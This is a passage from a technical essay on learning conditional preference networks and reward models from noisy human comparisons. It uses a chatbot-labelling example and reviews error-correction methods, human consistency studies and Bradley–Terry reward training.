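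The developer could try a wider neighbourhood, in which t attributes of the context change at once. Alanazi and colleagues define such neighbourhoods but prove their guarantee only for t = 1. With t = 2 there are 28 neighbours instead of eight, and the vote for the cluster of 16 becomes 15 to 13 for "short", which is correct. The margin is thin because changing more attributes makes it more likely that the parent is among them. In seven of the 28 neighbours the refusal has become an answer, so even a labeller who reads everything correctly votes "long". The wider vote stays correct with up to six wrong answers out of 28, a slightly smaller share than two out of eight, and takes three and a half times as many questions.

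Widening the neighbourhood does not help with a labeller who misreads every refusal written in technical language, because those answers fit two networks equally well. The developer would need another kind of evidence. An easy way to get it would be to ask the labeller, alongside some of the comparisons, whether the chatbot answered the question or declined it. A labeller who says that a refusal was an answer reveals the misreading directly, which more questions about length could never do.

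## Answers that vary at random

Suppose the labeller now makes only random errors, and each answer is wrong with probability ε. A constant ε is a simplification, since people probably make more mistakes when two replies are almost equally good, but it makes the effect of the errors easy to calculate.

The tree algorithm asks about tone in two opposite contexts and starts looking for a parent if the answers differ. Both true answers are "warm", so the labeller's answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of this is

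ε(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)ε = 2ε(1 − ε),

or 18% when ε is 10%. As with persistent errors, each false reversal leaves tone with a parent that it does not have.

Seven of the nine attributes in the example have no parent. The chance that none of the seven shows a false reversal is 0.82⁷, or about 25%, so the developer has about a 75% chance of finding at least one dependency that does not exist.

Errors also hide real dependencies. The labeller's true answers about length are "long" and "short", and one mistake makes them match. This too happens 18% of the time, and the chance of missing the parent of length or apology, or both, is 33%. A missed dependency is harder to notice than a false one because two matching answers give the developer no reason to ask anything else, while a false reversal leads to three more questions, which might expose the mistake.

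All 24 answers are right with probability 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

### Repeating the question or changing the context

The obvious remedy is to ask each question r times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of a wrong majority at no more than exp(−2r(½ − ε)²). If the developer accepts a 5% risk of any mistake in the 24 majorities, each one can have a risk of 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. Solving for r gives

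r ≥ ln(24/0.05) / (2(½ − ε)²).

The inequality is cautious. Exact binomial probabilities show that far fewer repeats are enough.

| Error rate | At least one false dependency, no repeats | All 24 answers right, no repeats | Repeats needed (Hoeffding) | Repeats needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 29% | 16 | 5 |
| 10% | 75% | 8% | 20 | 9 |
| 20% | 93% | 0.5% | 35 | 19 |

Asking each of the 24 questions nine times takes 216 queries. At a 10% error rate, the developer can cut this by more than half by repeating each question only until one answer leads by three. Each question is then asked fewer than four times on average, for a total of about 90 queries, and about one result in 730 is wrong. At a 20% error rate, the lead has to be five and the total is about 200.

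The number of repeats needed per question depends much more on the error rate than on the number of questions. It grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate's distance from one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a labeller who is wrong 40% of the time would need about 309 repeats per question.

All of this assumes that the repeats are independent, which is doubtful when a labeller sees the same two replies nine times in an afternoon. They will remember what they said, so a random error becomes a persistent one. The developer could spread the repeats over several days. They could also disguise the repeats by using replies to a question about a different medicine, but would then have to assume that the labeller's preferences are the same for both medicines.

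Voting over neighbouring contexts helps with random errors as well as scattered persistent ones. For the swap between a long and a short refusal, an error-free labeller votes 7 to 1. With a 10% error rate, that vote fails or ties about 2.3% of the time. For tone, where all eight neighbours agree, the vote fails or ties 0.5% of the time. Over the whole run of 192 questions, the chance of at least one failure is 26%.

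If the developer also counts the answer to the original question, there are nine votes and no ties. The run then takes 216 questions and fails about 6% of the time, while asking each question nine times takes as many questions and fails 2% of the time. The higher failure rate seems worth accepting, because repeating a question doesn't correct a persistent error, and a developer rarely knows in advance which kind of error a labeller makes.

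### Testing for dependence across many answers

Both remedies try to make each answer reliable before the tree algorithm uses it. Statistical learners instead accept unreliable answers and look for dependencies across many of them. When Allen, Siler and Goldsmith wrote *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* (2017), they knew of only one earlier method for learning CP-nets in general from noisy choices that people had already made, a hypothesis-testing method that Liu and co-authors published in 2013.

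The chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two things are related, shows how a hypothesis test can find a dependency. Suppose the developer has 100 answers about length, 50 for replies that answer and 50 for refusals, with random values for the other seven attributes. At a 10% error rate, the labeller says "long" about 45 times out of 50 for answers and 5 times out of 50 for refusals. If the response made no difference, one would expect about 25 of each answer in each group. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

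4 × (45 − 25)² / 25 = 64.

This statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time, so a value of 64 is very strong evidence that the preference over length depends on the response.

Because the other attributes vary at random, the developer can use the same 100 answers to test all eight candidate parents of length. Doing this for all nine attributes takes 900 answers and 72 tests, and in 70 of those tests there is no real dependency. With a 5% false alarm rate, they would produce 3.5 false dependencies on average. The unprotected tree algorithm produces only 1.26 on average from its 24 questions, so testing at this rate can do worse despite using far more data. The developer needs a stricter threshold. Raising it from 3.84 to about 11.5 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and the two real dependencies are still well above it.

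Randomizing the contexts matters too. If the developer used replies that the chatbot had written, most refusals would probably include an apology and most answers would not. The test would then falsely report that the labeller's preference over length depends on apologies, even if the labeller never made a mistake.

Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues (2017), in *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data*, update the network as answers arrive. Their algorithm scores possible dependencies with measures from information theory and uses the Hoeffding bound to choose which attribute's preferences to make conditional next. They show that this selection method is asymptotically optimal and report that the algorithm was effective on synthetic and real data.

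Information gain, a common measure of this type, is the number of bits by which knowing another attribute reduces uncertainty about an answer. Before the developer knows whether a reply answers or declines, the labeller seems equally likely to prefer a long or a short reply, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once the developer knows, a 10% error rate leaves 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. For the preference over tone, every attribute has a true gain of zero.

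Gains measured on a small sample vary by chance, and the Hoeffding bound gives a margin of error that shrinks as answers accumulate. The developer adds a parent only when its gain beats that of the next best candidate by more than this margin. At 99% confidence, a lead of 0.53 exceeds the margin after nine answers. At a 20% error rate, the gain falls to 0.28 and the developer needs 30 answers. These figures are for a single decision, and a developer who makes dozens needs a higher confidence level and more answers for each.

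Another defence against false dependencies is to penalise complexity. Herin (2025), in *Learning Preference Models*, tried this on numerical utilities written as sums of terms, where each term can involve several attributes. The learner was given 140 noisy ratings of outcomes with ten attributes, and its objective penalised the total weight of the terms it used. None of the learned terms were spurious when each true term involved only one attribute, but about 20% were when true terms involved up to four. The penalty seems to work best when there are few true dependencies, which is where the unprotected tree algorithm does worst.

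### Answers that contradict each other

Random errors can also make a set of answers contradictory. Suppose a labeller makes these four comparisons between replies without an apology, and only the last one is a mistake:

- a short refusal over a long refusal
- a short answer over a short refusal
- a long answer over a short answer
- a long refusal over a long answer

Inconsistent comparisons can form a circle that ranks a long refusal above itself. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Inconsistent Examples*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) look for the best consistent part of a set of such comparisons. Each comparison has a weight and gets a 1 if the learner keeps it or a 0 if not. The aim is to keep the largest total weight without any circles. They use branch and bound, a search that skips whole groups of options once it can show that none of them beats the best solution so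 far.

With equal weights, dropping any one of the four comparisons works equally well, but three of the four choices discard a true answer. The weights therefore have to carry some information about which answer is likely to be wrong. For example, if they counted how often the labeller had given each answer, the mistake would usually have the lowest weight.

This approach does not address the false dependencies described at the start of the section. A labeller who says "warm" in context A and "formal" in context B has compared four different replies, so there is no circle to break. Even the answers to all 2,304 swaps would contain no circle if that "formal" were the only mistake. A chain of improvements that changes the response, length or any other attribute can't return to the same context, so no other route connects the two replies. The answers are therefore consistent, although they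 imply a very odd preference about tone.

Circular preferences may not always be mistakes. A doctoral thesis defended in May 2025 at LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, adds bilinear terms to an additive utility so that it can represent such preferences.

Allen and colleagues let the learned network disagree with some of the comparisons. In their example, a sandwich shop uses its subscribers' past purchases to predict what they want, so it cannot choose its questions. Each candidate network scores 1 for every comparison it orders as the customer did, −1 for every comparison it orders the opposite way, and 0 for every pair it leaves incomparable. The network's fitness is its average score.

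To search for the fittest network, they write each tree CP-net as a short code. For nine attributes, the code has eight whole numbers between 1 and 10, which describe the graph, and nine bits, which describe the preference tables. Every code corresponds to exactly one network, which again gives 10⁸ × 2⁹ possibilities. Changing one element of the code produces a neighbouring network, so each network has 81 neighbours. The program starts from a random code and usually moves to the fittest neighbour, but 30% of the time it moves to a random one to avoid getting stuck. When it stops improving, it starts again from another code, and after ten starts it returns the best network it has found.

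Tests of the program used random networks with 10, 15 and 20 attributes, 100 comparisons per test, and noise settings of 4%, 8% and 16%. The learned networks ordered only a modest share of the comparisons correctly, but on average this was at least 75% of the original networks' share. The learned networks also usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the original networks did.

The program probably beat the true network by fitting some of the noise, because it was scored on the same comparisons it had learned from, errors included. The noise was also heavier than the settings suggest. At the 16% setting, the simulated customer gave the wrong answer to 16% of the pairs that their network ordered and an arbitrary answer to 16% of the pairs that it did not order. In the chatbot example, the network leaves most pairs unordered. If the labeller's network generated the data, only 49% of the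 comparisons would follow from it, 9% would contradict it, and the other 41% would be between options it does not order. The experiment shows that local search copes with messy data, but not how often the program finds the right dependencies.

### One inconsistent labeller or several who disagree

Allen and colleagues list three reasons why a customer's choices might conflict. The customer might click the wrong item, choose something a guest will also like, or grow tired of a favourite. Their method treats all three as noise, although only the wrong click is a mistake.

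The same blurring appears in work on disagreement between people. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that asks about swaps and accepts an attribute's table once enough swaps support its entries. The published abstract presents the problem as contradictions between several users. The manuscript version presents it as incoherence in one user's preferences or in noisy data, and the title of an earlier version ended with "from noisy data". The algorithm may well run the same way on both kinds of data, but the results mean different things.

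Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a warm tone in every context, 30% prefer a formal tone in every context, and each person makes mistakes 10% of the time. If the developer asks one person about tone in two contexts, the answers differ 18% of the time. If a different person answers for each context, each says "formal" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, and their answers differ 45% of the time. If labellers were split this way on all seven attributes without a parent, the chance of at least one false dependency would rise from 75% to 98%. No labeller's preference depends on context, so the increase would come entirely from giving the two questions to different people.

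The developer can fix this at no extra cost by giving both test questions about an attribute to the same person. The developer can also estimate ε by asking that person the same question twice. If their two answers differ 18% of the time, their error rate is about 10%, and any disagreement between people beyond what that error rate explains is a real difference in preferences.

More answers reduce error but not disagreement. If half the labellers want short refusals and half want long ones, the vote on refusals stays close to a tie however many people take part. Even a clear majority can mislead. Take three labellers who never make mistakes:

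| Labeller | Wording | Tone | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | plain | warm | bullet points |
| Second | plain | formal | paragraphs |
| Third | technical | warm | paragraphs |
| Majority | plain | warm | paragraphs |

None of the three has the preferences in the bottom row. A developer might still choose that network as a compromise, but it would be wrong to call the minority answers errors. A probabilistic CP-net can instead record what share of people hold each preference.

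### Keeping a probability for every network

The tree algorithm is fragile because it treats each answer as certain. Herin gives an example of the same problem with numerical utilities. Several options lie on a line, from the best on one criterion and worst on another to the reverse, and the decision-maker's utility is a weighted average of the two criteria. The best option is always at one end of the line, so one comparison identifies it by showing which criterion has the larger weight. If that answer is wrong, the program recommends the opposite end, which is the worst option.

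Bayesian elicitation avoids this by keeping a probability for every possible model of the person's preferences. Each answer makes the models that predicted it more probable and the others less probable, but never rules any out. Suppose the developer knows that the labeller's error rate is 10% and initially gives tone a 50% chance of having a parent, with all eight candidates equally likely. The labeller then wrongly says "formal" in context B, and the binary search again ends at the worked example.

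| Answers so far | Warm in every context | Formal in every context | Depends on worked example | Depends on another attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| "Warm" in A, "formal" in B | 9% | 9% | 10% | 72% |
| "Warm" to three search questions | 33% | 0% | 37% | 29% |
| "Warm" in B, asked again | 82% | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| "Warm" in B, asked a third time | 97% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

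After the search, the tree algorithm would report the worked example as the parent. The Bayesian developer can see that this is barely more likely than there being no parent, and that a quick follow-up question would help settle it. Repeating questions only where the answer is uncertain is more efficient than asking every question nine times.

The calculation depends on the error rate the developer assumes. If they think the labeller almost never makes mistakes, the answer "formal" in context B will count for too much. The repeats help only if the errors are random. If the labeller misreads context B the same way each time, the repeats will make the developer more confident in a false conclusion.

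In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) object that Bayesian methods need a prior distribution and take too long to compute for systems that must respond in real time. Computing time is less of a problem for a tree CP-net. Tone has only 18 possibilities, two without a parent and two for each of the eight candidate parents, so nine attributes need 162 probabilities. The developer still has to rule out cycles, and the number of possibilities grows quickly if attributes can have several parents.

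In their alternative, the program counts how many of the person's answers would be wrong if each possible model were true. It keeps every model whose count is within some margin k of the lowest. After the five answers about tone, the true model, in which the person prefers a warm tone everywhere, requires one mistake, while the false model, in which the preference depends on the worked example, requires none. A program that kept only the best fit would discard the true model, but with k = 1 it would keep both and continue asking questions.

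Escamocher and colleagues also show how quickly the true model's advantage over a false one grows with the number of questions. Suppose the two models give different predictions for K of the questions asked. The false model then makes on average K(1 − 2ε) more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kε(1 − ε)). With nine such questions and a 10% error rate, the average difference is 7.2 mistakes and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the false model is very unlikely to make fewer mistakes than the true one. Questions on which the models agree don't affect this difference, so it is better to choose questions on which the leading candidates disagree. In their tests, which included a comparison with a Bayesian method, they report high accuracy in recommending the option that the user likes most.

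*Noise-Tolerant Active Preference Learning for Multicriteria Choice Problems* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) presents a method that uses past answers to decide which questions to skip. It builds on a general method for learning from noisy labels that has a theoretical guarantee. Before asking about a pair, the method finds the best-fitting model that prefers the first option and the best-fitting model that prefers the second. If one has a much higher error rate on the answers so far, the method rules out every model with the same preference and skips the question. If the two fit about equally well, it asks. Herin's thesis reports tests of the approach on synthetic data.

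Escamocher and colleagues use weighted averages of scores on several criteria, and Herin and colleagues also allow functions in which criteria interact. Neither group learns CP-nets. Both assume that a higher score on a criterion is never worse, whatever the other scores are. Length could not be one of these criteria for the labeller in the example, who prefers longer answers and shorter refusals. The developer could replace it with a criterion such as "the length suits the response", but only after finding out that the labeller's preference about length depends on the type of response.

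## How consistently people answer

The calculations above assumed that the labeller answers wrongly 5%, 10% or 20% of the time. Experiments with people show how realistic those rates are, and offer some evidence on whether swaps get more reliable answers than other comparisons. In several of these experiments, participants chose between two descriptions of illness, or between two patients who needed the same kidney. As in the developer's questions, each option was a list of attributes with values. However, people may answer more carefully when the choice concerns health than when it concerns a chatbot's tone.

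### Easier to read but closer in value

When two replies differ in only one attribute, the labeller has less to read and nothing to trade off, so mistakes should be rarer. But the replies are also closer in value, which should make mistakes more common.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of an error depends only on the difference in reward between the two replies. Suppose that each of the six stand-alone attributes in the example adds 0.5 to the reward when it has the preferred value. A labeller comparing a warm reply with an otherwise identical formal one would then make the wrong choice 38% of the time. If one reply had the preferred value of all six attributes and the other had none, the difference would be 3 and the labeller would be wrong only 5% of the time.

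Ordinary pairs are rarely that one-sided. If the developer fixes the response, length and apology and picks the other six values at random, about a fifth of the pairs are exact ties. The labeller gets about 30% of the rest wrong, so it is fairer to compare the 38% with 30%.

The model may also underestimate how consistently people answer swaps. It predicts the same consistency for a gap of 0.5 whether the gap comes from a single difference or from several that partly cancel out. But someone who only mildly prefers plain wording might still choose it almost every time when nothing else differs.

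### Pairs that share some attributes

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, measured the benefit of simpler questions in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each participant got 21 questions asking which of two health states they preferred. The states were described by five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety), each with five levels of severity. Two of the five groups saw pairs that differed in all five attributes, and the other three saw pairs that had the same level of severity on three attributes. Some groups also saw colour-coded questions, with either shades of purple that darkened with severity or highlights on the attributes that differed.

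| Attributes held equal | Colour | Relative consistency | Dropped out during the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 13.7% |
| None | Shades of purple | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| Three | None | 1.00 | 9.6% |
| Three | Highlighted differences | 1.23 | 8.2% |
| Three | Shades of purple | 1.25 | 7.3% |

The consistency score multiplies every gap in value in a logistic model, so a higher score means fewer errors for the same gap. Holding three attributes equal raised the score by a third. Colour had no effect on its own, but combining it with shared attributes raised the score by about two-thirds. People who saw pairs with shared attributes also found choosing easier. The first three answers were less consistent than later ones only when pairs had no shared attributes.

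If the same multipliers applied to the swap between a warm and a formal reply, shared attributes would cut the error rate from 38% to 34%, and adding colour would cut it further to about 30%, the average for ordinary pairs. This is a rough guide at best, because the pairs in the experiment still differed in two attributes and a swap differs in only one.

The score also measures only how consistently people answer for a given gap. Pairs that share three attributes tend to have smaller gaps, which make wrong answers more likely. The experiment therefore shows that simplicity reduces random error, but not that people gave fewer wrong answers overall.

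Jonker and colleagues recommend shared attributes as a default, but they suspect that three out of five is too many. A pair with fewer differences reveals less about how people weigh attributes against each other, which is what such surveys usually aim to find out. Swaps reveal even less about this. A developer looking for parents, however, needs to know which attribute each answer is about.

Shared attributes also affect what people pay attention to. In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues report that people considered three of the five attributes when the survey used either shared attributes or colour coding, and four when it used both. This may be partly because an attribute that usually dominates is sometimes the same for both options, so people have to consider the others.

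Highlighting could backfire when learning a CP-net. An attribute's parent is always part of the context, so it has the same value in both replies. A labeller who focuses on the highlighted difference between a long refusal and a short one may not notice that both are refusals. They would then answer "long" each time, a persistent error that hides how their preference for length depends on whether the replies answer or decline. A model that gives each attribute a separate effect, as Jonker and colleagues' does, cannot detect this problem. A developer who uses highlighting should probably also mark whether the replies answer or decline, although this is only one of the eight candidate parents and the developer does not know in advance which one matters.

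### The same question on different days

Asking people the same question repeatedly measures random error more directly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 questions, six of which came up in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

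The first of two studies described patients by four features and analysed answers from 19 people. The second used five features and analysed answers from 52 people, who saw each repeated question twice per session. For each person and question, the researchers calculated stability, the share of answers that matched the person's more frequent choice.

The table below shows the six repeated questions from the second study. The middle column gives the number of features that favour each patient, assuming that longer life gained, more dependents, a longer wait, more working hours and less obesity are all favourable.

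| Features that differ | Features in favour of each patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 4 to 0 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 85.8% |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 86.4% |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 87.9% |

People almost never departed from their usual choice when most of the features favoured the same option, but they did so 12–14% of the time when the features conflicted. The number of features that differed between the options seems to matter much less. With five differences, people gave their usual answer 99% of the time on one question and about 86% of the time on others. Boerstler and colleagues found no compelling link between the number of differences and how consistently people answered, though they caution that their questions varied too little to settle this.

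The gap in value between the two patients was a better predictor of how stable people's answers were. The researchers used all of each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then calculated a score for each patient. Across the three questions with conflicting features, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (correlation 0.43).

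These results don't establish how consistently people would judge swaps. A swap's split of 1 to 0 resembles the splits in the questions that people answered with 99% stability, but its gap in value may be small, as in the less stable questions. None of the six questions had both a small gap and no conflict, so we can't tell from this study which matters more.

The changed answers look like random error, but they don't seem to occur at the constant rate assumed earlier. The rate was around 1% for some questions and 14% for others, and individual participants' stability on the conflicting questions ranged from 50% to 100%. Accidental selections explain little of this, since participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice, by more than four seconds on average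 for one question, which suggests hesitation more than carelessness.

If labellers make more errors on swaps when the gap in value is smaller, false dependencies will mostly involve attributes the labeller cares little about. In the tree algorithm, two test answers about an attribute with no parent would differ 47% of the time with a gap of 0.5, but 9% of the time with a gap of 3. Wrong table entries for unimportant attributes also do the least damage.

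### Mistakes and changes of mind

A larger follow-up strengthens the case for counting conflicts rather than differences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) described kidney patients by eight features and analysed answers from the 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three of five sessions. Six questions came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question.

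In two of the repeated questions, the patients differed on all eight features, but seven of those features favoured the same patient. In another two, the patients differed on only four features, with two favouring each patient. People answered the first two questions more consistently, even though the patients in them differed on twice as many features.

The true rates of random error are probably somewhat higher than these figures, because stability can't fall below 50% and a small number of repeats inflates it. Participants who completed three sessions answered each repeated question six times, and someone who tossed a coin for all six answers would average about 66% stability. Persistent errors don't lower stability at all. A participant who consistently misread "years on the waiting list" as years still to wait would get a perfect score.

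Some changed answers may reflect real changes in preference. To test for this, both groups of researchers fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often a person's models agreed. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a person's models for different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons. Models fitted to the choices of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated person never made mistakes, so random errors could account for some or all of the difference.

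The follow-up offers better evidence because it tracks changes over time. Random errors alone would produce as much disagreement between sessions a day apart as between sessions a week apart. Keswani and colleagues found that models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak, at −0.12. They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four tests, the error rate for the 153 people who were least stable on both measures rose with the number of questions since training.

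Keswani and colleagues also found that people with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. This could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired and looked only at the most important features. The developer should follow the new preferences in the first case and ignore them in the second. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers often can't tell which is happening from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

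This kind of drift fits neither definition of error used so far, and it is a particular problem for a method that asks questions in sequence. Suppose the labeller wants long answers and short refusals during the 18 test questions, but then stops paying attention to whether a reply answers or declines. The search for the parent of length then misses that attribute and ends at an unrelated one, such as the worked example, as it did after the misread question about tone. The developer can reduce the risk by finishing each attribute's tests and search in one sitting and repeating a test question at the end.

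In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulations to find out when choosing questions based on earlier answers stops being worthwhile. They simulated people who answered comparisons according to a utility function, and compared two of these adaptive methods with one that asked about random pairs.

- When the simulated person changed preferences partway through and there were few features, the Bayesian adaptive method recovered and soon beat random questions. After a drastic change with many features, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on answers that no longer applied.
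- When errors were more common for close calls, the Bayesian method still needed fewer questions than random selection. When the person's underlying weights varied at random, it had an advantage only if the variation was small.
- When the person's preferences had a very different structure from the model that the researchers fitted, adaptive and random questions performed about equally well. The cases they tested included people who combined features in ways that the model left out.

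None of the simulated people followed a CP-net, but the last result is directly relevant to conditional preferences. A method that scores each feature separately can't learn a preference for length that reverses depending on the response, however carefully the questions are chosen. The results on noise are more encouraging, because the kidney studies suggest that people make more errors on close calls, and the Bayesian method worked despite that kind of error.

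### Answers that depend on how people are asked

Repeating a question doesn't reveal errors caused by how the developer asks it, because the wording and instructions are the same every time. Two experiments varied these.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the rules of a simple delivery game, including how many points each event was worth, and then asked them to compare pairs of short paths taken by a vehicle. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's judgments. Because the researchers had set the points, they could check what each answer was based on. The two main possibilities they considered were that people compared the points earned on each path (partial return) or how far each path fell short of the best possible decisions (regret).

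In one experiment, the screen displayed one of these two quantities for each path. Each group had 39 to 43 people, and their answers moved significantly towards whichever quantity they saw. A developer could not do this in practice, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance.

The other two methods are practical. Training people to compute either partial return or regret had a significant effect, with ten people per group. When people trained in one game and then judged paths in another, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that regret took too much effort to calculate, and participants in the regret group reported more trouble staying focused.

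Changing only the question had small effects. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect in the intended direction. In a version of the game that involved chance, with ten people per group, neither of two alternative questions significantly increased agreement with the quantity it was meant to promote. The statistical tests seem to treat each answer as independent, although each person gave dozens, so the evidence is probably weaker than the significance levels suggest.

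The resulting shifts are persistent because everyone who gets the same instructions may lean the same way. For the chatbot, "Which reply is more helpful?" might lead a labeller to favour long replies even among refusals, while "Which reply would you rather receive?" might not. To prevent errors, a developer could also train labellers to check whether a reply answers or declines before they judge its length. The failure with regret is a reason to keep such rules simple. Labellers may also learn the developer's assumptions and repeat them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change only how people express their preferences, but a developer who doesn't know the labeller's preferences can't check that training has left them unchanged.

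Labellers' beliefs about the system also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

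People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving slightly more than people who had seen the car drive well, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment shows that beliefs can affect answers, but not how much an ordinary labeller's beliefs distort them.

Such a belief acts like a parent missing from the list of attributes. A labeller who has seen the chatbot give a wrong dose might say every time that they prefer it to decline questions about painkillers. Their answers would look consistent, but they would fit a CP-net that applies only while the belief lasts. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of what the system currently does, which would at least give them similar beliefs.

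### Agreement between labellers

Developers often check the quality of their data by measuring how often two labellers agree. Both random errors and real disagreement lower this figure. If two people have identical preferences and each makes a random error 13% of the time, about the rate for the conflicting kidney questions, they agree only 77% of the time. If labellers misread a question in the same way, they agree more often but give worse answers.

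The kidney data show how hard these influences are to separate. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models of different people agreed on 73% of comparisons, while models of the same person on different days agreed on 80%. Much of the disagreement between people could therefore come from inconsistency within each person, so the 73% alone could exaggerate how much people differ over who should get a kidney.

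Language-model labellers also have reason to disagree because they have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing this, and showing that the labellers' judgments often differ.

### Testing swaps against ordinary pairs

None of the experiments described here gave the same people both swaps and ordinary pairs and compared the dependencies recovered from each. Jonker and colleagues compared different groups of people, used no swaps and did not look for dependencies. In the kidney studies, the same people answered a range of questions, but the patients in the repeated questions always differed in at least three features.

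In a suitable experiment, each labeller would answer both kinds of question about the same chatbot replies and repeat some of them on another day, and the learned preferences would be tested on held-out comparisons. Labellers would also need to say whether each reply answered or declined, to catch persistent misreadings. On the figures at the start of this section, two answers to the same swap would differ 47% of the time, against about 43% for a random ordinary pair, including ties. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take around 2,200 repeated questions of each kind, or 100 people who each answered 22 swaps and 22 ordinary pairs twice.

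## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Most chatbot developers fit a reward model to comparisons between whole replies to the same prompt, and the replies usually differ in several ways at once. These developers don't choose swaps or try to find out which attributes depend on which.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) scaled this approach up to neural networks. Labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from video games and robot simulations. They could pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Most of the tasks could be learned with five hours of labelling or less, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe with a formula.

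### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two replies, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the labellers' actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum over all comparisons of

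−ln P(chosen reply over rejected reply).

A choice adds 0.11 to this loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls training with this loss the canonical way to build a reward model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the method amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so only the differences between those rewards are meaningful.

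The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies with high rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained chatbot ‖ original chatbot).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained chatbot's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rewards and any errors in them therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour exponentially.

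Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but a reply's reward is implicit and depends on how much more likely the trained chatbot is to write that reply than the original chatbot was.

### A length bonus that ignores refusals

Suppose labellers prefer the longer of two answers 80% of the time and the shorter of two refusals 80% of the time. The developer has many comparisons between replies that differ only in length, and 90% of them are between answers. Overall, the longer reply wins

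0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the comparisons.

A reward that is linear in the attributes adds a fixed amount for each attribute value, so it has a single weight for length. The best-fitting weight is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The model then predicts that labellers will prefer a long refusal to a short one 74% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. More data of the same kind won't correct this error, because 1.05 is already the best fit for a single weight. The weight stays positive as long as more than half of the comparisons are between answers.

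Training the chatbot on this reward makes the problem worse. Suppose 20% of the original chatbot's refusals are long and β is 0.5. With the linear reward, the ideal solution makes 67% of refusals long, while a correct reward would make fewer than 2% long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity among the biases that this kind of training can amplify.

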